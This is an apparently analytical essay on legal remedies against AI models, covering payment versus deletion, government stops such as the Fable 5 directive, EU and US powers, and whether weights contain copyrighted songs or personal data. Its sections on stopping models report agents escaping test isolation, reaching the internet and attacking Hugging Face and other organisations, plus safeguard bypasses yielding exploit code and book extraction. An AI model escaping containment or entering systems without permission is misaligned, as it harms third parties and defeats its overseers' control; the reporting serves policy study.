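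A court could instead try to measure how much worse the model would be without the novels, but the result depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose either of two collections of novels is enough to teach a model to write good dialogue, and that this skill adds $20 million to the model's value. Removing one collection would not lower that value, because the other is still there, but removing both would lower it by $20 million.

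The Shapley value is a formula from game theory that researchers have applied to training data. It averages what each collection adds across every order in which the developer could have added them. Whichever comes first adds $20 million and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each is worth $10 million. This seems fair, but an exact calculation for 10,000 separate novels would require training a model on each of 2^10,000 combinations, so a court could get only an approximation.

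The licence fee is closer to what the publishers lost, but calculating it requires a market price. That price depends on whether developers need a licence, which courts have not settled. Some authors would also refuse to license their work at any price. The fee is a weak deterrent too, because a developer that might not get caught does better to take the novels and pay only if it is caught.

If a court orders a $100 million model destroyed because the publishers own 0.01% of its training data, the developer also loses the value that came from the other 99.99%. If the owners of every other 0.01% had the same claim, 10,000 groups could each threaten to have the model destroyed.

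Even an order to delete the model might end in a payment, because, as Wilf-Townsend points out, a private claimant who wins such an order can agree not to enforce it in exchange for money. The publishers in the example could demand anything up to the model's full value to the developer. In private lawsuits, then, the choice between damages and deletion largely determines whether the judge or the claimant sets the price. A regulator can't easily make such a deal, because it would be selling permission to keep profiting from a violation.

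### Where payment falls short

Critics reply that a payment remedy lets a rich developer break the law if it can afford to. Anthropic's record $1.5 billion copyright settlement is less than 2% of the $81.3 billion in Entangled Text's headline about the company's listing. If damages are the only remedy, authors also lose the power to refuse permission.

The *Bartz* settlement partly answers this criticism, because it covers only past conduct. According to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, Anthropic gets no licence for future training, and authors keep any claims about what its models produce. If the company did the same thing again, it would have to pay again. But a developer that has paid for its past training can keep using the model it already has. Rohit Chopra raised this problem in 2019,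 when the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube. He objected that the fine would not reverse the value the data had added to YouTube's algorithm.

Payment works less well for privacy. Courts are often reluctant to put a price on a loss of privacy, so a person whose data a company misused may receive nothing. The harm can also be far greater than the data's market value. A record of a person's movements is worth little to an advertiser, but it could help a stalker find them. That person needs the company to stop disclosing the record, and compensation afterwards is a poor substitute. The same is true of people whose photographs Grok altered to make them look undressed.

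Payment works even less well for dangerous capabilities. If a model helped someone make a toxin, compensation would come too late for anyone the toxin killed, and the claims could exceed everything the developer owns. The threat of liability might make a developer more careful beforehand, but only up to the amount it could lose.

Payment is most convincing as a remedy for past copying when the owners already license their works and the developer can afford to pay and had some reason to think it was acting lawfully. It is much less useful against a company without money, such as the bankrupt Cambridge Analytica, which would probably have left a fine unpaid.

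## The case for stopping use of a dangerous model

When compensation would come too late, some people want a regulator to order the developer to withdraw a dangerous model or restrict who can use it. The developer keeps the weights, so it can fix the model and release it again.

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, and nobody has to work out what the weights contain. A stop also preserves evidence that deletion would destroy, and a regulator that turns out to be wrong can reverse it. Suppose a regulator learns of a way around a model's safeguards and estimates a 5% chance that it will lead to an attack costing $5 billion. The expected damage is

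0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million.

If the model is worth $10 million a day to its developer and users, and engineers need 20 days to fix the problem, a stop costs $200 million and is worth ordering. Deleting a model worth $2 billion would not be worth ordering. This calculation assumes that the stop prevents the attack, which it won't if the attackers have their own copy of the weights.

The FTC's five-year ban on face recognition in Rite Aid's shops was an order of this kind, though the FTC combined it with deletion.

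### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez argues that stopping an AI system depends mainly on who has the power to do it, and less on building a good switch. The evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez then resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

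In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the other 241, private organisations such as the developer stopped the system in 76, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32. Courts and government agencies together stopped the system in about 8% of all incidents.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to do it. Among systems that act on their own over several steps, such as driverless cars and software agents, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. New legal powers may therefore be least useful for the kind of system that most worries safety researchers, although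 35 cases is a small sample.

The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, so it doesn't describe AI in general. A company that quietly stops a system before it does harm is unlikely to appear there. Perez also uses a strict definition, under which withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but Perez counts the incident as one without a stop.

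The classifications are also uncertain. The two models gave the same answer in 80% of incidents when classifying what had stopped the system, but in only 60% when classifying whether a stop had been feasible. Corrected for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The rules also counted deepfakes spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that platforms can't reliably screen for deepfakes would reclassify many of the 506 cases as technical. The finding that stops are rare in the database is therefore more secure than the finding that the obstacle is usually legal.

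Perez's survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Chinese measures and two South Korean acts. California's requirement has little to do with dangerous models. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

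Perez reaches seven in 40 by counting 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots separately. Counting them as one entry would make the share seven in 28. The 40 also include voluntary company policies, which can't bind anyone. More importantly, none of the seven fully specifies when a stopped system may resume operation.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

The clearest example of a government stopping a general-purpose model is the US order of June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

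Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend all access to two models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately and contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

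Anthropic complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

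The point about other models is good, because withdrawing one product achieves little if an attacker can use another. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and the government hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the government knew of something worse.

Mythos became available again before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The decision fits the case for controlling access, since the department let a few organisations use the more dangerous version while Fable was still unavailable to the public.

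For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the service blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

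The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision on X and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The order concerned users' nationality, so it had little to do with the repair, which closed one route around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the directive didn't require a classifier or specify what the company had to do to get the models back. The department that imposed the stop also decided when to end it. The public knows what the department's testers thought only from Anthropic, the company they tested.

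If CAISI really considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong too, it is hard to see a technical reason for the stop. The department may have wanted closer cooperation. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for research. It is unclear whether any of these promises was a condition for lifting the controls.

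Anthropic also proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

A regulator could use such a scale to announce in advance what would trigger a stop. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first criterion.

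### Proof of repair and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have a much clearer procedure for ending a stop. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the EU's regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. Like the Commerce Department, these regulators acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had formally established the cause. The FAA let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and it set no date for the fleet's return.

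The FAA ended the grounding 20 months later, in November 2020. Perez points out that it first specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Boeing had to change the flight-control software, and pilots needed new training. The return to flight required proof of these repairs but didn't require the accident investigations to be finished.

An order against an AI model could copy much of this. It could describe the danger, name the tests the model must pass, and have someone other than the developer run them and publish the results. Deciding what counts as a repair is harder. Boeing's engineers could trace the crashes to one software function and show that the new version behaved safely across a defined range of flight conditions. But nobody can list every prompt a user might try, and Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to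 bypasses. The order would therefore have to make the model's return depend on a maximum failure rate, or a limit on how serious a bypass could be, rather than proof that the fault was gone.

A regulator can also order a repair without stopping use. In December 2023, the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas because of a driver-assistance feature. The fix was a software update, and every car stayed on the road. The Commerce Department could perhaps have given Anthropic two weeks to block the reported technique while Fable stayed in service. Such an order would be reasonable if the bypass added little to what attackers can already do, but reckless if it gave them a dangerous new capability.

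### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk (large-scale harm from one of the most capable models), it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary.

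Under Article 93, the Commission may require the developer to meet its legal duties, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before requiring any of this, it can open a dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Unlike the Commerce Department in June, the Commission would therefore have a published legal basis and an established way to set conditions.

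A developer that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is €600 million. That might not be enough to make it comply if the model brings in most of its revenue.

Perez notes that the Commission can act on a general-purpose model's availability on the market, but not directly on a running system. The Act separately requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to have a stop button or something similar. The people overseeing the system can use it, but no public authority has the power to.

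The first test may come soon. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from cybersecurity tests onto the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The models hacked four companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing their answers and could open formal investigations that month.

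Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in tests. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test is no longer just research once the agents attack other companies, though the Act's drafters were probably thinking of planned trials rather than escapes.

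### Florida's motion and the proposals in Congress

Florida has asked for a much broader order than anything the Commerce Department imposed. On 28 September 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the requested order would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, bar OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, and stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

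The motion is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June. A summary of the suit by EPIC, a US privacy group, lists requests about children's data and misleading safety claims, but does not mention a request to halt development. The incidents disclosed over the summer seem to have changed what the state wants. Its motion cites the attack on Hugging Face, attempts to hack US government websites, and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site.

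Florida's best argument is that OpenAI had already accepted the need to slow down. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida claims in its motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No court appears to have ruled on the motion.

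A judge would have good reason to narrow the request. Florida's rules require as much detail in an injunction as the federal rules do, and "independent guardrails" could mean anything from an outside audit to a filter run by another company. The request also covers every new model, however harmless. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a federal judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. That case concerned a regulator's powers, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about a small model that only transcribes speech.

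Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.
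- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would then have to make its case before release, and the regulator would not have to race to stop a model already in use.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

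A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closest to stopping use while keeping the weights. Introduced in the House in July 2026, it would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Perez notes that the developer would have to preserve the weights and the system's operating data, which makes the bill almost the opposite of a deletion order.

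### Use inside the company

It is easy to see whether a company has withdrawn a product. When Anthropic disabled Fable, anyone with an account could check, but nobody outside the company could tell whether its engineers were still running the model. According to Anthropic, the June directive covered only foreign nationals, so the company's American employees could lawfully have kept using both models.

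Internal use of a model can also be dangerous, and a ban on offering the model to the public wouldn't prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the internet, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

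Outsiders can't easily tell when a company has stopped something internally. Perez reports that Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had interrupted its own development twice that year. It had undone part of a model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April, and had disclosed neither at the time.

Much of the work on a model can continue after its developer announces a pause. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. An order to stop "use" should therefore specify whether it covers employees' everyday use of the model, safety tests, further training, and training other models on the model's outputs.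 The order should usually allow safety tests, because the developer needs them to show that a repair has worked.

The court order also has to deal with work already under way. If an agent has placed orders or scheduled tasks on other companies' systems, switching off the model won't cancel them. The program that directs the agent may run on a different company's servers from the model, and it could keep running or restart elsewhere.

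European law places weak limits on a developer's internal use of a model. The AI Act's introductory text says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used purely internally, as long as that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer that withdrew a model from sale and kept it for research might therefore fall outside the Commission's powers.

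Government evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would help most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to a similar arrangement. Evaluators could compare what staff tell them with records of which models ran, on which machines and for whom. They would have a good chance of noticing if a large team kept using a forbidden model every day, but would be much less likely to notice a few engineers running a copy on machines the evaluators didn't know about.

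## Do the weights contain the material an order protects?

A developer that withdraws a model but keeps the weights may still be breaking the law, depending on what the weights contain. If they contain a song, every copy of the weights is also a copy of the song. The developer then infringes copyright again each time it loads the weights onto another server, even if a filter keeps users from ever hearing the song, and a court can order it to stop storing them. If the weights contain only statistics about music, the copying ended when training did, and a court has much less reason to restrict their use or storage.

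The answer also matters to people who never trained a model. If the weights of Meta's Llama contain a novel, so does every downloaded copy of those weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it. The legality of many language models may depend on that decision.

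### What researchers have extracted

The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied this test to dozens of books and more than a dozen models. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and used the first 50 tokens as the prompt. Because the weights were open, they could calculate the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly:

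P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and their product, P, shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, P is about 0.5% for a 50-token passage. For P to reach 50%, the average probability has to be about 98.6%. A model that writes good English but hasn't learned the passage might give the correct token a probability of 50% on average, which would make P less than one in a quadrillion. So if a model has an even chance of reproducing 50 tokens of a novel, it has almost certainly learned that particular passage.

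Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing passages that cover 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The figure for a similar-sized model from Meta's first Llama generation was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. Most of the models tested had not memorised most of the books. Harry Potter is an extreme case, probably because so many websites quote or copy it.

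These tests used models without filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial services. The researchers asked each model to continue a book from its opening words, kept asking for more, and measured the share of the book that came back in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter book, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 76.8% and xAI's Grok 3 reached 70.3%, though the researchers made no attempt to get around their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8%, but only after the researchers tried many random variations of the first request until one got through. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed far more variations, and it refused to continue after 4%.

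All four models are now old. The 4% for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret because the model may have memorised little of the book, or it may have memorised a lot and refused to produce it.

### The Munich rulings

The Munich Regional Court has twice held that weights contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, songwriters and music publishers in Germany, brought both cases.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models 4 and 4o contained the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court accepted that this exception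 covers the copies a developer makes to build its training set. But it held that the exception doesn't cover copies that remain in the model.

The court refused OpenAI's request for a grace period to comply. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court acknowledged how hard it is to remove training data from a model, but still put the burden on the provider. The law firm suggests that compliance may take a mix of filters, licences and retraining. But a filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, where the court found them, and retraining takes months. If GEMA enforced the order at once, OpenAI's only quick ways to comply would be to buy a licence or take the models off German servers.

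On 31 July 2026 the same chamber ruled against Suno, this time over the music of six songs rather than the lyrics. The judgment (Munich Regional Court I, 2026) explains in detail how the judges reasoned from the outputs to the weights.

Suno accepted that it had trained its model on the songs, which it had copied from YouTube. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in a song's lyrics, its title and a style such as "Latino Pop", with no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The judges listened to the results in court and recognised the originals. Suno argued that the lyrics had steered the model towards the tune by fixing the number of syllables and the stresses, but the judges replied that the same words fit countless melodies. They also ruled out coincidence because the pieces were too long and too complex, which left the weights as the source of the music.

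Suno also argued that its model is far too small to hold even 1% of its training data. The judges called this irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model held six songs. A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 70B shows that their logic was right. Its weights take up about 140 gigabytes and its training text about 60,000 gigabytes, so the model can't hold most of that text. But the first Harry Potter book takes up less than half a megabyte, about 0.0003% of the size of the weights.

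A weaker point in the ruling is that the judges refused to appoint an expert to examine whether the model had stored the songs. They considered the outputs sufficient evidence and said Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation. An appeal court might want more than that, particularly since Suno disputes that outputs can show what the weights contain.

### What the 176 prompts show

GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other four songs, 338 times in all. For each song, it then gave the court only the output that showed the infringement most clearly.

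The judgment does not measure how often Suno reproduced "Atemlos", so the 176 attempts don't establish a rate of one in 176. Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, which gave GEMA about 352 to choose from. GEMA says that more than one of them infringed, but the true share could be anywhere between one in 352 and all of them.

Choosing the best of 352 recordings does make a coincidence more likely, but not by enough to help Suno. Suppose that a melody has 20 notes and that a model which had never encountered it would guess each note correctly half the time, which is generous. The chance of a full match is then

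(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

for one recording, and about 1 in 3,000 for the best of 352. For a phrase of only eight notes, the chance is 1 in 256 per recording, and GEMA could have expected one or two matches by luck. The court's inference therefore depends on long matches, and it found them. A later claimant with a four-bar phrase and thousands of prompts would have a much weaker case.

The selection matters more if a court wants to know how easily users can get the song. One clear output can show that the song is in the weights, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary user would ever hear it. Suno argues that users don't normally paste in entire lyrics. GEMA replies, citing forum posts, that the practice is common.

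### From memorisation to an unlawful copy

German courts define a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The Munich judges held that the model's weights fix the songs, because the weights are stored on a server and determine what the model produces. Suno objected that nobody can point to the part of the weights that holds a song. The judges answered by comparing the model to certain JPEG images, whose information is scattered throughout the file, and noted that an MP3 file is a copy even though it omits some of the sound.

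They went further than they needed to, holding that a copy exists even if extracting it takes special knowledge and full access to the weights. On that view, the weights may contain an unlawful copy of a song even if no user could ever obtain it through the service.

The judges also ruled on the training, which took place in the United States. A German statute allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer in one court, and the judges read it as covering acts abroad. They then applied US law and rejected Suno's defence of fair use. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* explains how they distinguished two US rulings in favour of AI developers, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In those cases nobody had shown that the outputs closely reproduced the works or harmed the market for them. The court granted a permanent injunction even though Suno argued that GEMA had not met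 the US requirements for one, known as the *eBay* test. US courts have yet to decide the record companies' claims against Suno, and they are not bound by the Munich court's reading of American law.

Neither Munich ruling is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case is still pending. MLex's *OpenAI to focus on ‘memorization’ in appeal against Munich court copyright ruling* reports that the company plans to challenge the finding that its models memorised the lyrics. It is unclear whether Suno has appealed. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each of the four bans on Suno if it puts up €150,000 as security. Since both rulings come from the same chamber, the second adds little independent support to the first.

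The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole Union, but it may not do so soon. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher, the court's adviser Szpunar (2026) recommended in November that the court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He discussed the trained model anyway, but said that some of his views on such hypothetical points were provisional.

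### What Suno could do to comply

The order against Suno contains four bans, all of which apply only if GEMA has not consented:

- **Training:** Suno may not copy the songs in the United States to train a model that generates music.
- **Storage:** it may not store them in Germany as "parameters or other data structures" in such a model, as it did in versions 3.5 and 4.
- **Offering:** it may not offer people in Germany such a model, or a service that uses one.
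- **Output:** it may not produce and publish altered versions of the songs in Germany like those GEMA submitted.

Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, whatever it does about the model. The options look like this:

| Step | Training | Storage | Offering | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a licence from GEMA for all four uses | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
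| Retire versions 3.5 and 4 | Depends on future training | Satisfied, unless a newer version contains the songs | Same | Same |
| Retrain without the songs and retire the old versions | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Move the servers out of Germany | No effect | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Add a filter | No effect | Not satisfied | Probably not satisfied | Satisfied, if it works |

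Getting a licence is the simplest way to comply with the order. Two weeks after the judgment, Suno announced a deal with the music company BMG, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). But the order requires GEMA's consent, and it is unclear whether the BMG deal covers any of the six songs. Even GEMA may not be able to license all six, because one of the three authors of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" never signed over the relevant rights and could still object.

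Suno may lose little by retiring the two versions, since it said when it settled with Warner Music in November 2025 that it would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. But a newer model that had also memorised "Daddy Cool" would presumably break the ban too, because German courts read such bans as also covering conduct that is essentially the same.

Retraining would be harder for Suno than for a developer removing a book, because GEMA's claim concerns the compositions. Cover versions, live recordings and karaoke tracks of "Daddy Cool" all contain the composition, so Suno would have to find them among millions of recordings.

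Suno could easily move its model out of Germany. An outside provider keeps copies on machines there, mainly so that the service responds faster for users in Germany. If Suno moved those copies to Switzerland, it would no longer store the songs in Germany, and its German users might notice a slight delay. The offering ban would still apply, so Suno would also have to block users in Germany. It could then keep the same weights on American servers and sell the service everywhere else. The training ban wouldn't prevent this, because it forbids making new copies for training and doesn't mention models Suno has already trained.

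Suno says it already has filters that block copyrighted lyrics, but they may not work well. The court cites a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues, *Bob's Confetti*, which found that Suno's model could produce music close to the original from nonsense lyrics that sound like the real ones. A filter that looks for the exact words would miss these lyrics.

The order uses strong language about copies in the weights, but it doesn't require Suno to destroy any models. The storage ban adds pressure mainly because Suno can't comply with it by using a filter.

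### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It was left with a claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

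Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy", because they are purely the product of patterns learned in training. Getty had argued that something can be an infringing copy without keeping a copy inside it. She replied that it must have contained one at some point. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* quotes her conclusion that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

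The conflict with the Munich ruling is smaller than it seems. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty never claimed that the model stored its photographs. The judge therefore didn't have to weigh evidence of memorisation like GEMA's. Such evidence exists for Stable Diffusion, though it is thin. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data of an early version and generated 500 new images from each one's caption. They recovered near-exact copies of 94 originals, about 0.03% of those tested. A claimant who owned one of those 94 photographs would have had a better argument than Getty's.

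Getty argues that the model is an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge allowed an appeal on this point, which she said could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case from 10 November 2026 and doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

If Getty wins, English law would go further than the Munich ruling in one respect. A claimant would have to prove only that the developer copied the work in training, whether or not the model had memorised it, so *Sandman Slim* would count as much as Harry Potter. But the ruling would cover only weights that somebody brings into the country. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, expects it to reach the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion but presumably not the version that runs on servers abroad. Stability, like Suno,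 could escape much of the order by choosing where to keep the weights.

### Do language models store personal data?

Data protection regulators face the same question about people's names and addresses. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. It said that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numbers that express how tokens relate to one another, and that these numbers no longer carry information about any particular person. It accepted that researchers can sometimes extract training data, but didn't think this meant the model itself stores personal data.

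If Hamburg's data protection authority is correct, the right to erasure applies to what a user types in and what the service produces, but not to the weights.

The EDPB rejected the general version of Hamburg's claim five months later, in Opinion 28/2024. It held that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. A model can count as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

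The extraction experiments support the EDPB's view. A model that can recite a long novel can also store the biography of a celebrity, which appears on thousands of pages. Hamburg may still be right about most people, whose details appear once or twice in trillions of tokens. But its argument about tokens and numbers would also imply that a model can't contain the Harry Potter books, which go through the same process. A developer in Germany could rely on Hamburg's view that its weights contain no personal data, even though Munich's judges hold that they contain pop songs.

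### What is fact and what is definition

Much of this dispute is about things experts can measure for a given model and a given work. They can test whether the model produces the passage far more often than a model that never trained on it would, how long the matches are, and how much of the work they cover. They can also test how many attempts it takes to get the passage and whether the user already needs to have part of the text. They can infer little about one novel from the results for another, even in the same weights.

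A court cannot determine by measurement how probable an output must be before the weights count as a copy. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current US law will most likely take a functional approach, finding a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, but they consider this an unsatisfying policy. (Lemley has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would very likely contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to classify because it produced nearly the whole Harry Potter book, but only after researchers got around its safeguards.

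The Munich court's definition is broader. It includes parts of works and copies that only an expert with the weights could reach, and EU law can protect an extract as short as 11 words. Suppose a model reproduces a 50-token passage from a novel once in 10,000 attempts. That is far too often to be chance, so the weights contain the passage in some form. It would probably not count as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test, but it might under the Munich court's definition. The two sides could therefore agree on every number in the expert's report and still disagree about whether the developer may keep the weights.

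A ban on storing a work in a model therefore needs a threshold, just as an order about output does. Without one, the developer can't tell whether its next model complies. The order against Suno sets no threshold and refers only to what happened in versions 3.5 and 4. Nobody has measured how often it happened.

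## Can anyone show that data has been removed from the weights?

GEMA proved that Suno's weights contained six songs by playing the court one recording of each. If Suno altered the weights and said the songs were gone, no recording could prove it, because an output that sounds nothing like "Daddy Cool" shows only that one attempt failed to produce the song. An expert could look for proof in the weights themselves, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that they contain it.

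### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that two different datasets can produce the same weights. Their argument starts from how training usually works. The program takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the weights, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b.

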